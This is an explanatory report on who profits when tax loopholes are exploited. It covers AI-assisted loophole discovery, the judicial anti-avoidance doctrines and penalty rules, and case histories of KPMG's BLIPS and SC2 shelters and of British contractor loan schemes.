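# Who captures the gains when AI makes finding tax loopholes cheap

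## What is a tax loophole, and what does it take to profit from one?

A tax loophole is a gap between the wording of a tax rule and the purpose its authors had in mind, which someone can use to pay less tax. Every tax system has them, because legislators write rules in general terms and taxpayers arrange their affairs in ways that legislators did not foresee. In the United States, tax law runs to hundreds of thousands of pages of statutes, court decisions and official guidance. The lawyers who know it well enough to find the gaps work mostly for companies and wealthy individuals, and many charge more than $1,000 an hour, according to Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*

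Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now offer a cheaper way to search for loopholes. In November 2025 the same three researchers published what they believe is the first publicly disclosed tax strategy generated by such a model. In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) they call it "probably a loser in court". Most of the work of making money from a loophole comes after finding it.

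### Avoidance, evasion and shelters

Tax avoidance means arranging one's affairs to owe less tax while claiming to obey the law. A freelance designer who delays a December invoice until January, so that the income falls into the next tax year, is avoiding tax. Tax evasion means illegally hiding income or misstating facts. The same designer evades tax if she takes payment in cash and leaves it off her return. Unlike an evader, an avoider can disclose every fact and still claim the saving, because the dispute is about law.

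A loophole is a gap in tax law that some tax avoidance relies on. In 2017 Congress capped the income tax deduction for property taxes, but the cap did not apply until 2018, so some people tried to pay their 2018 property tax early and deduct it in full. Just before the end of the year the IRS, the federal tax agency, ruled that most of these prepayments did not qualify.

A tax shelter is a packaged arrangement that mainly produces a tax saving, often through an artificial loss. A dentist might pay a promoter (a firm or person who designs or sells shelters for a fee) to join a partnership that buys a building at an inflated paper price and gives the partners deductions based on that price. The Treasury regulation *Substantial understatement of income tax* defines a plan as a tax shelter if avoiding or evading income tax is more important than any of its other purposes. Saving through a retirement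 plan does not count, since Congress created that tax break for people to use.

### Loopholes as software flaws

In *Hacking the Tax Code*, an essay on his site Schneier on Security, the computer security specialist Bruce Schneier treats tax law as a set of algorithms that turn a year's financial information into a tax bill. Like any code of that size, it has bugs. A typing error in the 2017 tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls a bug a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it, and nobody could profit from this one. His example of a vulnerability is the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which companies such as Google and Apple used to avoid US tax. It arose from the way several countries' tax laws interact.

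In this vocabulary, a loophole is a vulnerability, and an avoidance strategy is an exploit, a worked-out method of using the flaw. The accountants and tax lawyers who search for loopholes are the black-hat hackers, who break into systems for gain. The vocabulary excludes much of what people commonly call loopholes. When lobbyists persuade Congress to add a special break for oil and gas partnerships, the tax code works as Congress intended, and Schneier counts the lobbying as hacking the legislature.

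From this comparison, Schneier predicts in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) that AI models, which have become very good at finding flaws in software, will be equally effective on tax law. He is confident that the major investment banks are already searching tax law this way in secret, but he offers no evidence. He also expects loopholes to be fixed more slowly than software flaws, because vendors can patch software in days while a country generally takes years to amend its tax code, with lobbyists pressing legislators to leave the loophole alone. By November 2026 he was describing the trend as under way, warning in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026) of people feeding an AI the world's tax codes and telling it to look for profitable loopholes.

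A software exploit works or fails immediately because a computer executes a flawed instruction exactly as written. A tax exploit, by contrast, is secure only after a judge has upheld it or the IRS has let it pass, and judges can look beyond the wording of the law.

### What courts do with schemes that obey the letter of the law

American judges have done so since *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. A company held shares that had risen in value, and its shareholder wanted to take them out and sell them at a low rate of tax. She used a short-lived subsidiary to present the transfer as a corporate reorganisation, which received favourable tax treatment. The steps met the literal definition of a reorganisation, but the courts taxed her anyway, because dodging a shareholder's taxes was not the kind of reorganisation the statute was meant to cover. The appeal judges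 did not object to the motive itself. A passage in *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) shows that they were ready to accept an elaborate scheme to escape tax, provided that the taxpayer had done what the statute was meant to cover.

Three overlapping doctrines have grown up around that idea, and the IRS training text *Judicial Doctrines Used to Combat ATS* explains each of them:

- **Substance over form.** A court taxes what happened in reality and disregards the legal labels. The rule is lopsided, since the IRS can generally recharacterise a transaction while taxpayers must usually live with the form they chose.
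- **Step transaction.** A court treats a chain of formally separate steps as one transaction if they belong together. If an owner sells land to a lightly taxed company that resells it the same afternoon to a buyer already lined up, the court may see a single sale by the owner.
- **Economic substance.** A court denies the tax benefit if the transaction has no real point apart from the tax.

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into statute in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must now meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it other than its effect on that tax. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) reports that the IRS used the doctrine sparingly until 2022 and has asserted it aggressively since.

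The case of Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, shows how far the economic substance doctrine can reach. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine* recounts how the company's planners spotted a gap between the effective dates of two provisions of the 2017 tax law and carried out a series of transactions, named Project Soy, to use it. In April 2026 a federal appeals court denied the company a $2.4 billion deduction and imposed a 40% penalty. According to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*, the judges held that the doctrine covers, at the least, any attempt to use tax provisions mechanically for a benefit that Congress did not intend, which is very nearly a definition of exploiting a loophole. But the vote was two to one, and in June the company asked the full court to rehear the case, as Bloomberg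 Law reported in *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal* (2026).

Taxpayers do sometimes win. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed losses on swaps of practically identical mortgages, a type of transaction the IRS had attacked as lacking substance. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* says that courts and the IRS often blur the doctrines, which fit poorly with a rules-based tax system. So nobody can be sure in advance whether a new scheme will survive a challenge.

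### Five stages from idea to saving

Many people make their living from that uncertainty. The first stage of their work is discovery, in which a lawyer, accountant or banker notices a gap and designs steps to use it. The designer's firm pays the salaries for this work and recovers the money later through fees. Figures for the cost are scarce. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that an expert needed at least nine hours per scheme to turn 36 publicly known schemes into workable steps and check them, or at least $9,000 per scheme at the rates they quote. Inventing a scheme from scratch presumably takes longer.

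Next, a law or accounting firm charges for an opinion letter, which gives its formal view of how likely the tax position is to survive a challenge. Banks, brokers, trustees, valuers and accountants then charge to set up the partnerships or trusts, make the trades, value the assets and prepare the returns. The strategy that the AI model generated requires a common trust fund, other investors willing to join it and a pair of offsetting financial bets, none of which a chatbot can supply.

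The fourth stage is sale to clients, where the promoter earns a fee. This stage often comes before implementation, and a company that designs a scheme for its own use skips it. The fifth stage is defence in an audit or in court, where litigators and expert witnesses are paid. Wood LLP's *Reasonable Basis Underdog* points out that a client may have only 30 days to answer an IRS query, and that an adviser can take much of the reply from an opinion letter already on file.

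Schneier's forecast fits this sequence. He expects AI to produce many tricks that do not work, and attorneys and accountants to verify the good ones, justify them and market them to wealthy clients. If he is right, AI will take over the first stage, and they will still charge for the rest.

### How confidence levels govern penalties

A taxpayer who loses owes the unpaid tax and interest. Whether the taxpayer also owes a penalty depends largely on how strong the position was when the return was filed. Advisers grade that strength against set standards, three of which matter most.

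| Standard | What it takes | Rough chance of winning | Effect on an ordinary item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | Real support in at least one relevant legal authority; "merely arguable" is not enough | 10–20% | No penalty if the taxpayer disclosed the position |
| Substantial authority | Supporting authorities carry substantial weight against the contrary ones | About 40% | No penalty, even without disclosure |
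| More likely than not | The position would probably survive a challenge | Over 50% | No penalty; matters chiefly for shelters |

The two lower percentages are rules of thumb from *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers*. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* notes that substantial authority has no official percentage. Opinion writers also use stronger grades, up to "will", which the Federal Bar Association's *Tax Return Positions, Penalties, and Penalty Defenses* (2022) defines as at least 90% confidence. Statutes, regulations, rulings, court decisions and similar sources count as authority, but an adviser's opinion does not, so buying an opinion letter does not strengthen a weak position.

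The standard penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax. For an individual, it applies once the understatement exceeds $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is larger. The rules are stricter for shelters, because the regulation gives no credit for disclosing a shelter item. For the wider class of "reportable" transactions, which people must declare to the IRS, the statute, as reproduced on OpenJurist, allows a defence only if the taxpayer disclosed the facts, had substantial authority and reasonably believed that the position was more likely than not correct. Opinion letters are valuable because, under the regulation, a person can show reasonable belief in a shelter's tax treatment by relying in good faith on a professional adviser who states unambiguously that the treatment is more than 50% likely to be correct.

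Return preparers who sign a return with an unreasonable position can owe the greater of $1,000 or half of what they earned from that return. Soled and Galler observe in *Tax Advice and AI* that AI now gives tax advice at little or no cost. But the regulation refers to a "professional tax advisor", and a chatbot has no licence or fee to lose, so its advice may replace a professional's analysis without giving the taxpayer the same protection.

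Even a good opinion letter may not protect a taxpayer from penalties. If a court finds that a transaction lacks economic substance, the penalty is 20%, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose it, and good faith is generally no defence. In *Patel* (2025), the Tax Court applied the 40% rate to people who had paid premiums to their own purported insurance companies. It also held that disclosure must come with the return (Tax Controversy 360, *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination*, 2025), so a taxpayer who discloses only after an audit begins still faces the higher rate.

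### Why a losing strategy can still pay

The regulation expressly bars an adviser who grades a position from counting the chance that nobody will audit the return, but the client is free to count it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish "viable" strategies, which are good enough to avoid penalties, from "correct" ones, which would win. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and the people who use them hope the IRS never examines them.

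Some invented figures show why that hope can be rational. Suppose a scheme saves a client $100,000 in tax, costs $20,000 in fees and is certain to lose in court. If the IRS never examines it, the client is $80,000 better off. If the IRS does, the client pays back the $100,000 plus a 20% penalty and ends up $40,000 worse off, before interest and legal costs. Let *q* be the probability that the IRS examines the return, notices the scheme and pursues it. Then:

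expected gain = $100,000 − $20,000 − *q* × $120,000

The client comes out ahead on average whenever *q*, the chance of detection, is below two-thirds. If that chance is 10%, this hopeless scheme is worth $68,000 to the client. Doubling the penalty to 40% lowers the threshold only to 57%, and an opinion letter that removes the penalty raises it to 80%. Unless detection is already likely, the penalty rate matters much less than *q*, which is why governments also require people to disclose certain schemes.

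### Who gains and who pays

Four parties share the gains and losses: the designers and sellers of a scheme, its users, the tax agency, and all other taxpayers. If the scheme in the example escapes notice, the sellers get $20,000, the user keeps $80,000 and the government loses $100,000, which other taxpayers cover through higher taxes, more public debt or fewer services. If the IRS catches it, the agency collects $120,000, minus the cost of the audit, and the user loses money. The sellers can profit even from a scheme that fails, because they usually keep their $20,000 unless the user sues or the government penalises them too.

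Cheap discovery could change that division by cutting into designers' fees, if clients no longer need to pay anyone for the idea. Schneier argues in *A Hacker's Mind* that the wealthy get more out of hacking rules because they can spend more on finding hacks, are better placed to use them, and can influence the officials who decide whether a hack becomes normal. AI weakens only the first of these advantages. Much may also depend on who searches first. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek et al., 2022) proposed that Congress or the Treasury use AI to find loopholes and close them before anyone profits. It warned that if large accounting or law firms found them first, the result could be a "huge, silent hit to the treasury".

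## Who captured the gains from the tax shelters of the 1990s and 2000s?

For about ten years up to 2004, some of the best-known accounting and law firms in the United States sold ready-made tax shelters to companies and very rich individuals. How the money was divided is unusually well documented, because Senate investigators subpoenaed the sellers' files and reviewed more than 235 boxes of emails, fee schedules and sales scripts. The main account of their findings is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003).

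The investigators used KPMG, then the country's third-largest accounting firm, as their main case study. KPMG denied promoting any tax shelters. The subcommittee's Democratic staff wrote the report, although staff from both parties worked on the investigation. KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing two years later, which supports the report's central charge.

### How KPMG turned advice into products

Promoters sold partnerships widely as tax shelters in the 1970s and 1980s, but advisers usually designed other shelters for a particular client who had asked for help with a tax problem. In the late 1990s KPMG's tax leaders decided to design generic schemes first and then look for buyers. Senior staff told the investigators that rival firms were already making money this way, that KPMG had done very well from one product it sold to banks, and that the new heads of the tax practice were keen on the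 approach.

In 1997 the firm set up a Tax Innovation Center, with about a dozen full-time staff, to get ideas for new schemes from its other tax professionals. They submitted ideas to the centre's "idea bank" on a form that described how the scheme would save tax, who would typically buy it and what average fee the firm could charge. The target for 2001 was 150 new ideas, and staff had submitted 122 by the end of May. The state and local tax group submitted the most, with 32.

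An idea then had to pass three reviews:

1. A "Tax Lab" of six or more specialists screened it for legal merit and for revenue.
2. The firm's technical experts in Washington decided whether it complied with tax law.
3. A professional practice department considered the risks to the firm, the wording of the opinion letters and the structure of the fees. Until 2002 this department had fewer than ten people working on tax.

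The process could take six months or more. KPMG's stated policy was to sell only products that were "more likely than not" to survive an IRS challenge, the confidence level that matters most for penalties on shelters.

The emails show how commercial pressure affected that grade. In 1999 the technical reviewer of a product called BLIPS resisted approving it for months while his superiors complained about the delay. He finally wrote that he did not like the product but could "reluctantly live with" a more-likely-than-not opinion. A senior colleague asked whether KPMG was "being paid enough to offset the risks of potential litigation" and recommended charging a great deal for the opinion because the IRS would clearly regard the deal as a shelter.

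Once the firm had approved a product, the person who had steered it through the reviews usually led the sales campaign. KPMG used software to search client records for likely buyers, and in at least one campaign staff searched confidential data that clients had supplied for their tax returns. Staff at a call centre in Fort Wayne, Indiana, cold-called potential buyers. In 2000 the head of the Washington experts asked his partners to spend five months concentrating on the group's sales goals and to put off work that earned no revenue. By 2003 KPMG listed more than 500 active tax products. Its annual tax revenue rose from $830 million in 1998 to $1.24 billion in 2001, though much of that came from ordinary tax work.

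Competitors did the same. Ernst & Young sold a shelter called COBRA, PricewaterhouseCoopers sold BOSS, and Deutsche Bank sold CARDS. In *Confidence Games*, a history of the shelter boom, Rostain and Regan attribute it to stiffer competition among professional firms, weaker norms against aggressive advice, and new financial instruments that made abusive shelters harder to detect. Demand was also rising because the stock-market boom had left many investors with very large tax bills, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

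### How BLIPS made a loss out of a loan

BLIPS, short for Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure, was one of the "Son of BOSS" shelters, named after PricewaterhouseCoopers' BOSS product. BLIPS gave a large paper loss to someone who had just made a large real gain, for instance by selling a company. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations illustrates it with a person who has $20 million of income to shelter.

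1. The client sets up a shell company and puts in $1.4 million in cash.
2. The shell borrows $50 million from a bank for seven years at 16% interest, roughly twice the market rate. To make up for the excessive interest, the bank hands over a further $20 million at the start, called a loan premium. The shell now holds $71.4 million.
3. The shell puts all of this into a partnership with affiliates of Presidio, an investment firm founded by two former KPMG tax professionals. The partnership takes over the debt, and a separate contract with the bank brings the interest back down to about 8% on the full $70 million.
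4. The partnership changes most of the money into euros, with a contract to change it back within 30 to 60 days, and places a few small currency bets. The bank insists on holding collateral worth 101% of everything it has lent, so it runs almost no risk.
5. After two to six months the client leaves the partnership, which repays the bank $50 million as the loan and $20 million as a "prepayment penalty".

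The premium is the present value of the extra interest. A borrower who pays eight percentage points above the market rate on $50 million overpays by $4 million a year, and seven years of those payments are worth about $20 million today. In economic terms, the bank had lent $70 million at the market rate and then taken the money back.

The tax saving depended on the client's "basis", the amount that tax law counts as a person's investment in an asset. Someone who sells an asset for less than its basis has a loss. When a partner puts borrowed money into a partnership and the partnership takes over the debt, that debt comes off the partner's basis. The opinion letters supported a calculation in which only the $50 million counted as debt:

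claimed basis = $71.4 million − $50 million = $21.4 million

Counting the premium as debt too, since the partnership had to repay it, gives a very different answer:

economic basis = $71.4 million − $70 million = $1.4 million

The client sold the assets that came out of the partnership, which were worth very little, and claimed a loss of about $20 million. The client could really have lost at most about $1.4 million.

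For the deal to have economic substance, the client needed a reasonable chance of a pre-tax profit. Presidio's own experts had told KPMG that the chance was remote. KPMG still drafted a statement for clients to sign, saying that they had independently reviewed the economics and believed they could make a reasonable profit. One client who bought a similar KPMG shelter said in a lawsuit that he refused to sign such a letter for nearly two months because he did not understand the transaction, and signed only as his filing deadline approached. In February 2000, a KPMG partner noted that all of the 66 or more BLIPS deals from 1999 had been closed out by the end of that year, although the loans were supposed to run for seven years.

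In September 2000 the IRS classified schemes of this type as "listed transactions", which are arrangements that it considers abusive and that people must disclose. KPMG then stopped selling BLIPS.

### Dividing the saving on a $20 million loss

Clients paid a fee of 7% of the loss they wanted, or $1.4 million for a $20 million loss. KPMG's internal description put the tax saving at 20% to 45% of the loss, depending on the client's tax rates, or $4 million to $9 million for a $20 million loss. The client would therefore keep $2.6 million to $7.6 million if the IRS never objected. The fee was 35% of the saving for a client at the lowest rate and about 16% at the highest.

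An email from Presidio to KPMG broke down the 7% for a typical deal.

| Item | Share of the loss | Amount on a $20 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Management fees | 2.75% | $550,000 |
| KPMG | 1.25% | $250,000 |
| Bank fees | 1.25% | $250,000 |
| Net return to "Class A", apparently the client's own stake | 0.91% | $182,000 |
| Trading loss | 0.70% | $140,000 |
| Interest and a guaranteed payment | 0.14% | $28,000 |
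| **Total** | **7.00%** | **$1,400,000** |

The management fees presumably went mainly to Presidio, which ran the partnership. The law firm Sidley Austin Brown & Wood is not listed separately, but the investigators found that it charged $50,000 for each BLIPS opinion letter, and another email suggests a fee of 0.3% of the loss. The letters were nearly identical, and in many cases the firm's lawyers apparently never spoke to the client, so almost all the work went into the first letter.

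Cheaper discovery would barely have changed the price of BLIPS. KPMG's share paid for months of internal review, its own opinion letter and the sales campaign, as well as for inventing the scheme. Even if KPMG had charged nothing, a client would still have paid 4.84% of the loss for the other items, excluding what was apparently the client's own stake.

### How much money was involved

KPMG gave the investigators these figures for the four products they studied. FLIP and OPIS were the forerunners of BLIPS, and SC2 was a different scheme for owners of private companies.

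| Product | Years sold | Deals | KPMG's revenue | Average per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 1996–1999 | 63 | $17 million | $270,000 |
| OPIS | 1998–1999 | 79 | $28 million | $354,000 |
| BLIPS | 1999–2000 | 186 | $53 million | $285,000 |
| SC2 | 2000–2001 | 58 | $26 million | $448,000 |

Other documents suggest that the true revenue was higher, with BLIPS alone bringing in closer to $80 million.

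The 186 BLIPS clients claimed losses of $4.4 billion, or nearly $24 million each. The 169 whose records showed the effect on their tax saved $1.4 billion, an average of more than $8 million. With fees and other costs at 7% of the losses, all 186 would have paid about $300 million. Before the IRS stepped in, these costs therefore took roughly a fifth of the tax saved, and the clients kept the rest.

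KPMG's shelters were part of a larger trade. An IRS consultant estimated that abusive shelters cost the government between $11 billion and $15 billion a year from 1993 to 1999. By October 2003 the IRS had identified about 6,400 individuals and companies that had bought abusive shelters or similar products, and almost 300 firms that appeared to have promoted them. According to Accounting Today, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 207 of the Fortune 500 had bought shelters from their auditor or another accounting firm between 1998 and 2003. The GAO's report, *Tax Shelters* (2005), cautions that some of the IRS data predate the rules restricting such sales by auditors.

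In *Public Accountants and the Tax Shelter Industry*, testimony to the subcommittee, the law professor Johnson (2003) concluded that the industry had done real damage to the national tax system. The sellers had lost very little by then.

### The IRS gets its money back

One reason was that breaking the disclosure rules cost so little. In 1998 a KPMG tax professional advised the firm not to register OPIS with the IRS, even assuming the law required it. He calculated that an average deal would earn KPMG $360,000 and risk a penalty of at most $31,000. He added that the IRS was not enforcing the rule and that no competitor registered such products, so KPMG would lose business if it complied. The head of the tax practice decided not to register OPIS.

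At Senate hearings in November 2003, three of the four largest accounting firms said they had stopped marketing these schemes, and Ernst & Young said it had disbanded the group responsible, according to Rankin's *Tax shelters come under Senate's harsh scrutiny*. The investigators were sceptical, because KPMG had opened a new sales centre as recently as 2002 and was still listing products with a minimum fee of $1 million.

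In 2004 the IRS offered to settle with clients who had used Son of BOSS shelters. They had to give up the entire claimed loss and, unless they had already disclosed the deal, pay a penalty of 10% or 20%. The IRS announced that 1,165 taxpayers had joined the settlement by March 2005 and that it had collected $3.2 billion in tax, interest and penalties. It counted about 1,800 users of the shelter in all. The typical payment was almost $1 million, but the average works out to about $2.7 million because a few people had sheltered very large gains. LawFuel reported that one taxpayer paid $100 million.

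About 400 of the others refused the offer, and the IRS excluded another 200, who had helped to market the shelter. In the Bangor Daily News' *IRS nets $3.2 billion in latest crackdown*, the IRS commissioner said that some participants had sold villas and yachts to raise the money. The IRS's *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative* later put the total above $3.7 billion, and Financial Advisor puts it at about $4 billion.

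In August 2005, KPMG, which had sold tax shelters, admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million (IRS, *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations*, 2005). In return, prosecutors deferred the case against the firm, and they dropped it after KPMG met the terms. The Department of Justice alleged that the shelters had produced at least $11 billion in phony losses and let wealthy people evade at least $2.5 billion in tax.

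Holding individuals responsible was harder. When the case against the firm ended in January 2007, 16 former KPMG partners and two other people still faced charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*. Later that year a federal judge dismissed the charges against 13 former KPMG partners and employees because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying the defendants' legal fees. In 2008 a jury convicted three of the remaining defendants: Presidio's two founders and a former partner at the law firm that wrote the BLIPS opinions.

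Other sellers also suffered. The Texas law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist, which had written opinion letters for Son of BOSS shelters, closed in 2007. Deutsche Bank admitted criminal wrongdoing in 2010 and paid about $554 million over a wider group of shelters.

### Who came out ahead in the end

A BLIPS client with a $20 million loss and the lowest tax rate paid $1.4 million to save $4 million in tax. If the IRS never caught the deal, the client finished $2.6 million ahead. A client who settled with a 20% penalty repaid the $4 million and owed another $800,000. Including the $1.4 million already spent, that client finished $2.2 million behind, before interest and legal costs. On those numbers, buying BLIPS was profitable on average if the chance of the IRS catching it was below about 54%, or about 70% for a client at the highest rate.

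In the late 1990s a buyer could reasonably believe that the chance was well below that. Selling the same product many times raised the chance, because the law required promoters to keep lists of their customers. Once the IRS had condemned the product and obtained the list, it could find the buyers without examining returns one by one. KPMG understood some of the danger of repeated sales. The head of its professional practice department told the investigators that he sometimes ended sales of a product because a judge who saw many identical deals might conclude that KPMG had orchestrated them. He initially authorised 50 sales of BLIPS, but the firm made 186.

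Clients who settled therefore ended up worse off than if they had paid their tax. Some sued KPMG for selling them an illegal shelter, and more than a dozen of these lawsuits were under way by 2003. Others paid KPMG again, this time for help defending the shelters it had sold them. KPMG kept a list of "friendly" lawyers and sent clients under audit to them. One BLIPS client hired a law firm from the list, which then engaged KPMG to help with his defence.

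KPMG lost money on these products too. Its $456 million payment was more than three times the $124 million it reported earning from all four, and more than double even the higher estimates of its revenue. Deutsche Bank's documents show earnings of more than $33 million from OPIS and expected earnings of more than $30 million from BLIPS, far less than it eventually paid. The partners and bankers who shared the profits at the time may have done better than their firms, but the investigators did not trace how much those people kept.

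In the Son of BOSS cases it settled, the Treasury recovered the tax with interest and usually a penalty. But the usual three-year limit for assessing extra tax was too short for the IRS to examine all the participants it had identified, and anyone who escaped for that reason kept the full saving. Son of BOSS was also not typical. In 2003 an IRS database of unresolved shelter cases showed a potential tax loss of about $85 billion, more than twenty times what the settlement eventually raised. That figure was only an estimate of what was in dispute, but it suggests that many users of less notorious shelters had a better chance of keeping their gains.

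### Why so few people could buy or sell

Good ideas for shelters were fairly common. KPMG's staff proposed more than a hundred in a year, and ideas spread quickly between firms. KPMG, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Wachovia Bank all sold the FLIP shelter. Firms needed expertise mostly for the slower work of resolving the legal objections to a scheme, drafting its documents, and fitting its loans, partnerships and currency trades to the tax theory.

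Bank credit was much scarcer, because every BLIPS client needed a bank to lend about fifty times the client's own stake and very few banks would. Deutsche Bank provided credit lines of up to $2.8 billion for BLIPS, HVB nearly $2.5 billion and NatWest more than $1 billion. The banks faced hardly any risk of losing the money, but they worried about their reputations. The Deutsche Bank executive who approved BLIPS asked staff to keep a low profile, exclude any customer involved in litigation and stop at 25 customers. The bank eventually took part in more than 50 deals. When it grew nervous about lending more under its own name, one of its officials proposed lending the money to HVB, which would lend it to the clients.

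Secrecy also kept the trade small. KPMG's staff had to obtain a signed confidentiality agreement before scheduling a meeting about BLIPS. They explained the firm's shelters on whiteboards and took back written materials before the client left. This made it hard for clients to compare prices or consult an independent adviser, and it slowed the scheme's spread to people who might have copied it more cheaply. Secrecy also hid the shelters from the IRS. Some KPMG staff even reported clients' gains and losses through a trust, so that only one small net figure appeared on the personal return. A KPMG expert warned colleagues that such returns were misleading and perhaps false.

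KPMG could also find suitable clients more easily than an outsider. It already prepared tax returns for wealthy people and audited the companies they ran. According to one internal memo, many, perhaps most, of the people its shelter group was targeting were directors, officers or shareholders of companies KPMG audited. A clever lawyer working alone would have lacked both these introductions and a famous name to put on the opinion letter.

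Finally, the client needed a large gain, because a $20 million loss is useful only to someone with a comparable amount of income to set it against. Many buyers seem to have had such income only once. According to an official finding cited in Financial Advisor, the median income of Son of BOSS investors in 2005 was $470,355. At that income, using up a $20 million loss would take more than 40 years. The figure comes from several years after the deals, when the stock-market boom was long over, so it fits Rostain and Regan's description of customers who included newly rich founders and employees of internet companies.

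### Was it only a matter of wealth?

KPMG did try to sell to smaller customers, most determinedly with SC2, a shelter for owners of S corporations, which are private companies whose profits count as the owners' personal income. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes an owner whose company earns $3 million a year. The company issues new non-voting shares equal to nine times its existing shares, and the owner "donates" them to a tax-exempt organisation. On paper, that organisation now owns 90% of the company and 90% of its profit, or $2.7 million a year, on which it pays no tax. The company pays out little or none of that profit. After two or three years it buys the shares back for perhaps $100,000, and the original owner takes out the accumulated profit, some or all of it taxed at the lower rate for capital gains.

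KPMG's sales campaign for SC2 looked like mass marketing. The firm bought or compiled lists of S corporations in several states, one with 3,184 companies, and telemarketers called thousands of them. Many were car dealers, home builders, estate businesses and architects. In December 2001, a KPMG tax expert complained that the firm seemed intent on selling SC2 to "virtually every S corp with a pulse" and warned that such a wide campaign would attract the IRS. A sales guide suggested telling hesitant clients that places were running out, or even that the product was no longer available, to provoke them into buying. As a last resort, staff could mention insurance that would cover the tax benefits if the IRS won, and at least half a dozen buyers took out a policy.

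Despite all this effort, KPMG sold SC2 to only 58 companies. One obstacle was a shortage of partners, just as a shortage of bank credit had limited BLIPS. Only certain tax-exempt bodies could hold the shares without paying tax, and few of those were interested. Two public pension funds, one for firefighters and police in Los Angeles and one for firefighters in Austin, took part in more than half of the deals. A client in Atlanta backed out just before signing a deal with a $3 million fee, apparently because he had never supported any of the available organisations.

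SC2 was also expensive. Clients paid less for it than for a typical BLIPS deal, where the 7% charge on the loss came to more than $1.6 million. But the minimum fee was $500,000, and KPMG itself earned more from each SC2 deal than from each BLIPS deal. The company in the Senate example would have paid at least a sixth of a year's profit. KPMG also planned to charge again when the owners took their money out, and one such deal brought in about $1 million, double the original fee.

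The buyers of these shelters all had a large amount of taxable income of the right kind and a seller who could supply the other parties to the deal. Wealth alone does not explain who bought them. About 60% of the Fortune 500 do not appear among the companies that bought shelters from accounting firms, though some may have used banks or law firms instead, and nearly all the business owners on KPMG's lists either declined or never received an offer they could use. The fees also excluded everyone below a certain size. A builder whose company made $300,000 a year could have understood SC2 perfectly and still had no use for it, because the minimum fee exceeded the company's profit.

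## What happened when tax schemes were sold to ordinary taxpayers?

Other promoters did sell schemes to people like the builder who was too small for SC2. Some of their customers lived on a salary or a day rate and had never used a tax scheme before. Whether such customers benefit depends on more than being able to buy:

net gain = tax saved − fees − any tax, interest and penalties paid later

Access to a scheme can spread to tens of thousands of people while the net gain stays with the sellers.

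### Partnerships for doctors and dentists

In the 1970s and early 1980s, American promoters sold shares in limited partnerships to doctors, dentists and other well-paid professionals. A limited partner invests money but doesn't help run the business, and can lose no more than the amount invested. The partnership pays no income tax itself but passes its profits and losses to the partners, who report them on their own returns. Until 1986, partners could generally deduct these losses from their salaries when calculating taxable income.

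Real estate suited this purpose because the law let owners deduct the cost of a building much faster than the building wore out. From 1981 they could deduct it over only 15 years. Suppose ten doctors each put $10,000 into a partnership, which borrows another $900,000 and buys an apartment block for $1 million. The rent, after running costs, is $105,000 a year and just covers the interest on the loan, so the partnership loses no money. But it also deducts about $65,000 a year for the cost of the building, so it reports a loss of that amount, and each doctor deducts $6,500 from other income. At the top tax rate of 50%, that saves each doctor $3,250 a year, enough to recover the $10,000 in just over three years. The deductions increase the taxable profit when the partnership sells the building, but the law taxed much of that profit at a lower rate.

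Most of the saving came from the loan, which let the doctors deduct the cost of a building worth ten times what they had invested. In 1976 Congress began to restrict deductions based on loans that investors were not personally required to repay, but it exempted real estate.

Many of these deductions were lawful, and some investors did well. Others paid inflated prices or lost their deductions in an audit. Figures on the buyers, the promoters' fees and the final tax bills are much less complete than for the later schemes, so the most useful part of this case is how it ended.

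The Tax Reform Act of 1986 ended it by limiting how investors could use passive losses, rather than by targeting particular schemes. Congress defined a "passive activity" as a business in which the taxpayer does not materially participate, so nearly all limited partners' losses are passive. Passive losses can now offset only passive income, so they no longer shelter a salary. Investors carry unused losses forward until they have passive income to offset or sell their whole stake. The same law cut the top tax rate to 28%, which reduced the value of the remaining deductions.

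Congress phased in the new rule over about four years but applied it to partnerships that people already owned. The promoters had taken their fees at the start, but the doctors in the example would have been left with shares in a building that earned them no cash, and other buyers no longer had a tax reason to want such shares.

### Contractors paid in loans

The best-documented scheme for people on middle incomes is British. *Independent Loan Charge Review 2025* (McCann, 2025) traces it to trusts that large accounting firms designed in the 1990s. A company paid money into a trust, which lent it to directors and senior staff on easy terms with no fixed repayment date. The company hoped to avoid the income tax and National Insurance (a payroll contribution) that it would have owed on a bonus. In 2002 a tribunal accepted that such loans were genuine.

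Ray McCann, a former tax inspector whom the government appointed to review the affair, says promoters then "industrialised" the idea. In 2000 Britain had introduced rules known as IR35 to tax some contractors more like employees. From about 2005 promoters offered the trust scheme to individual contractors as a simple way round IR35. The scheme eventually reached fairly low-paid workers in the National Health Service.

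In a typical version, an "umbrella" company formally employed the contractor and invoiced the client. It kept a fee, paid the contractor roughly the minimum wage with tax deducted, and passed on the rest as a loan that hardly anyone expected to repay. Many promoters advertised take-home pay of more than 80% of the contract's value. One explained on the same page that "the less you earn the less tax you are liable for".

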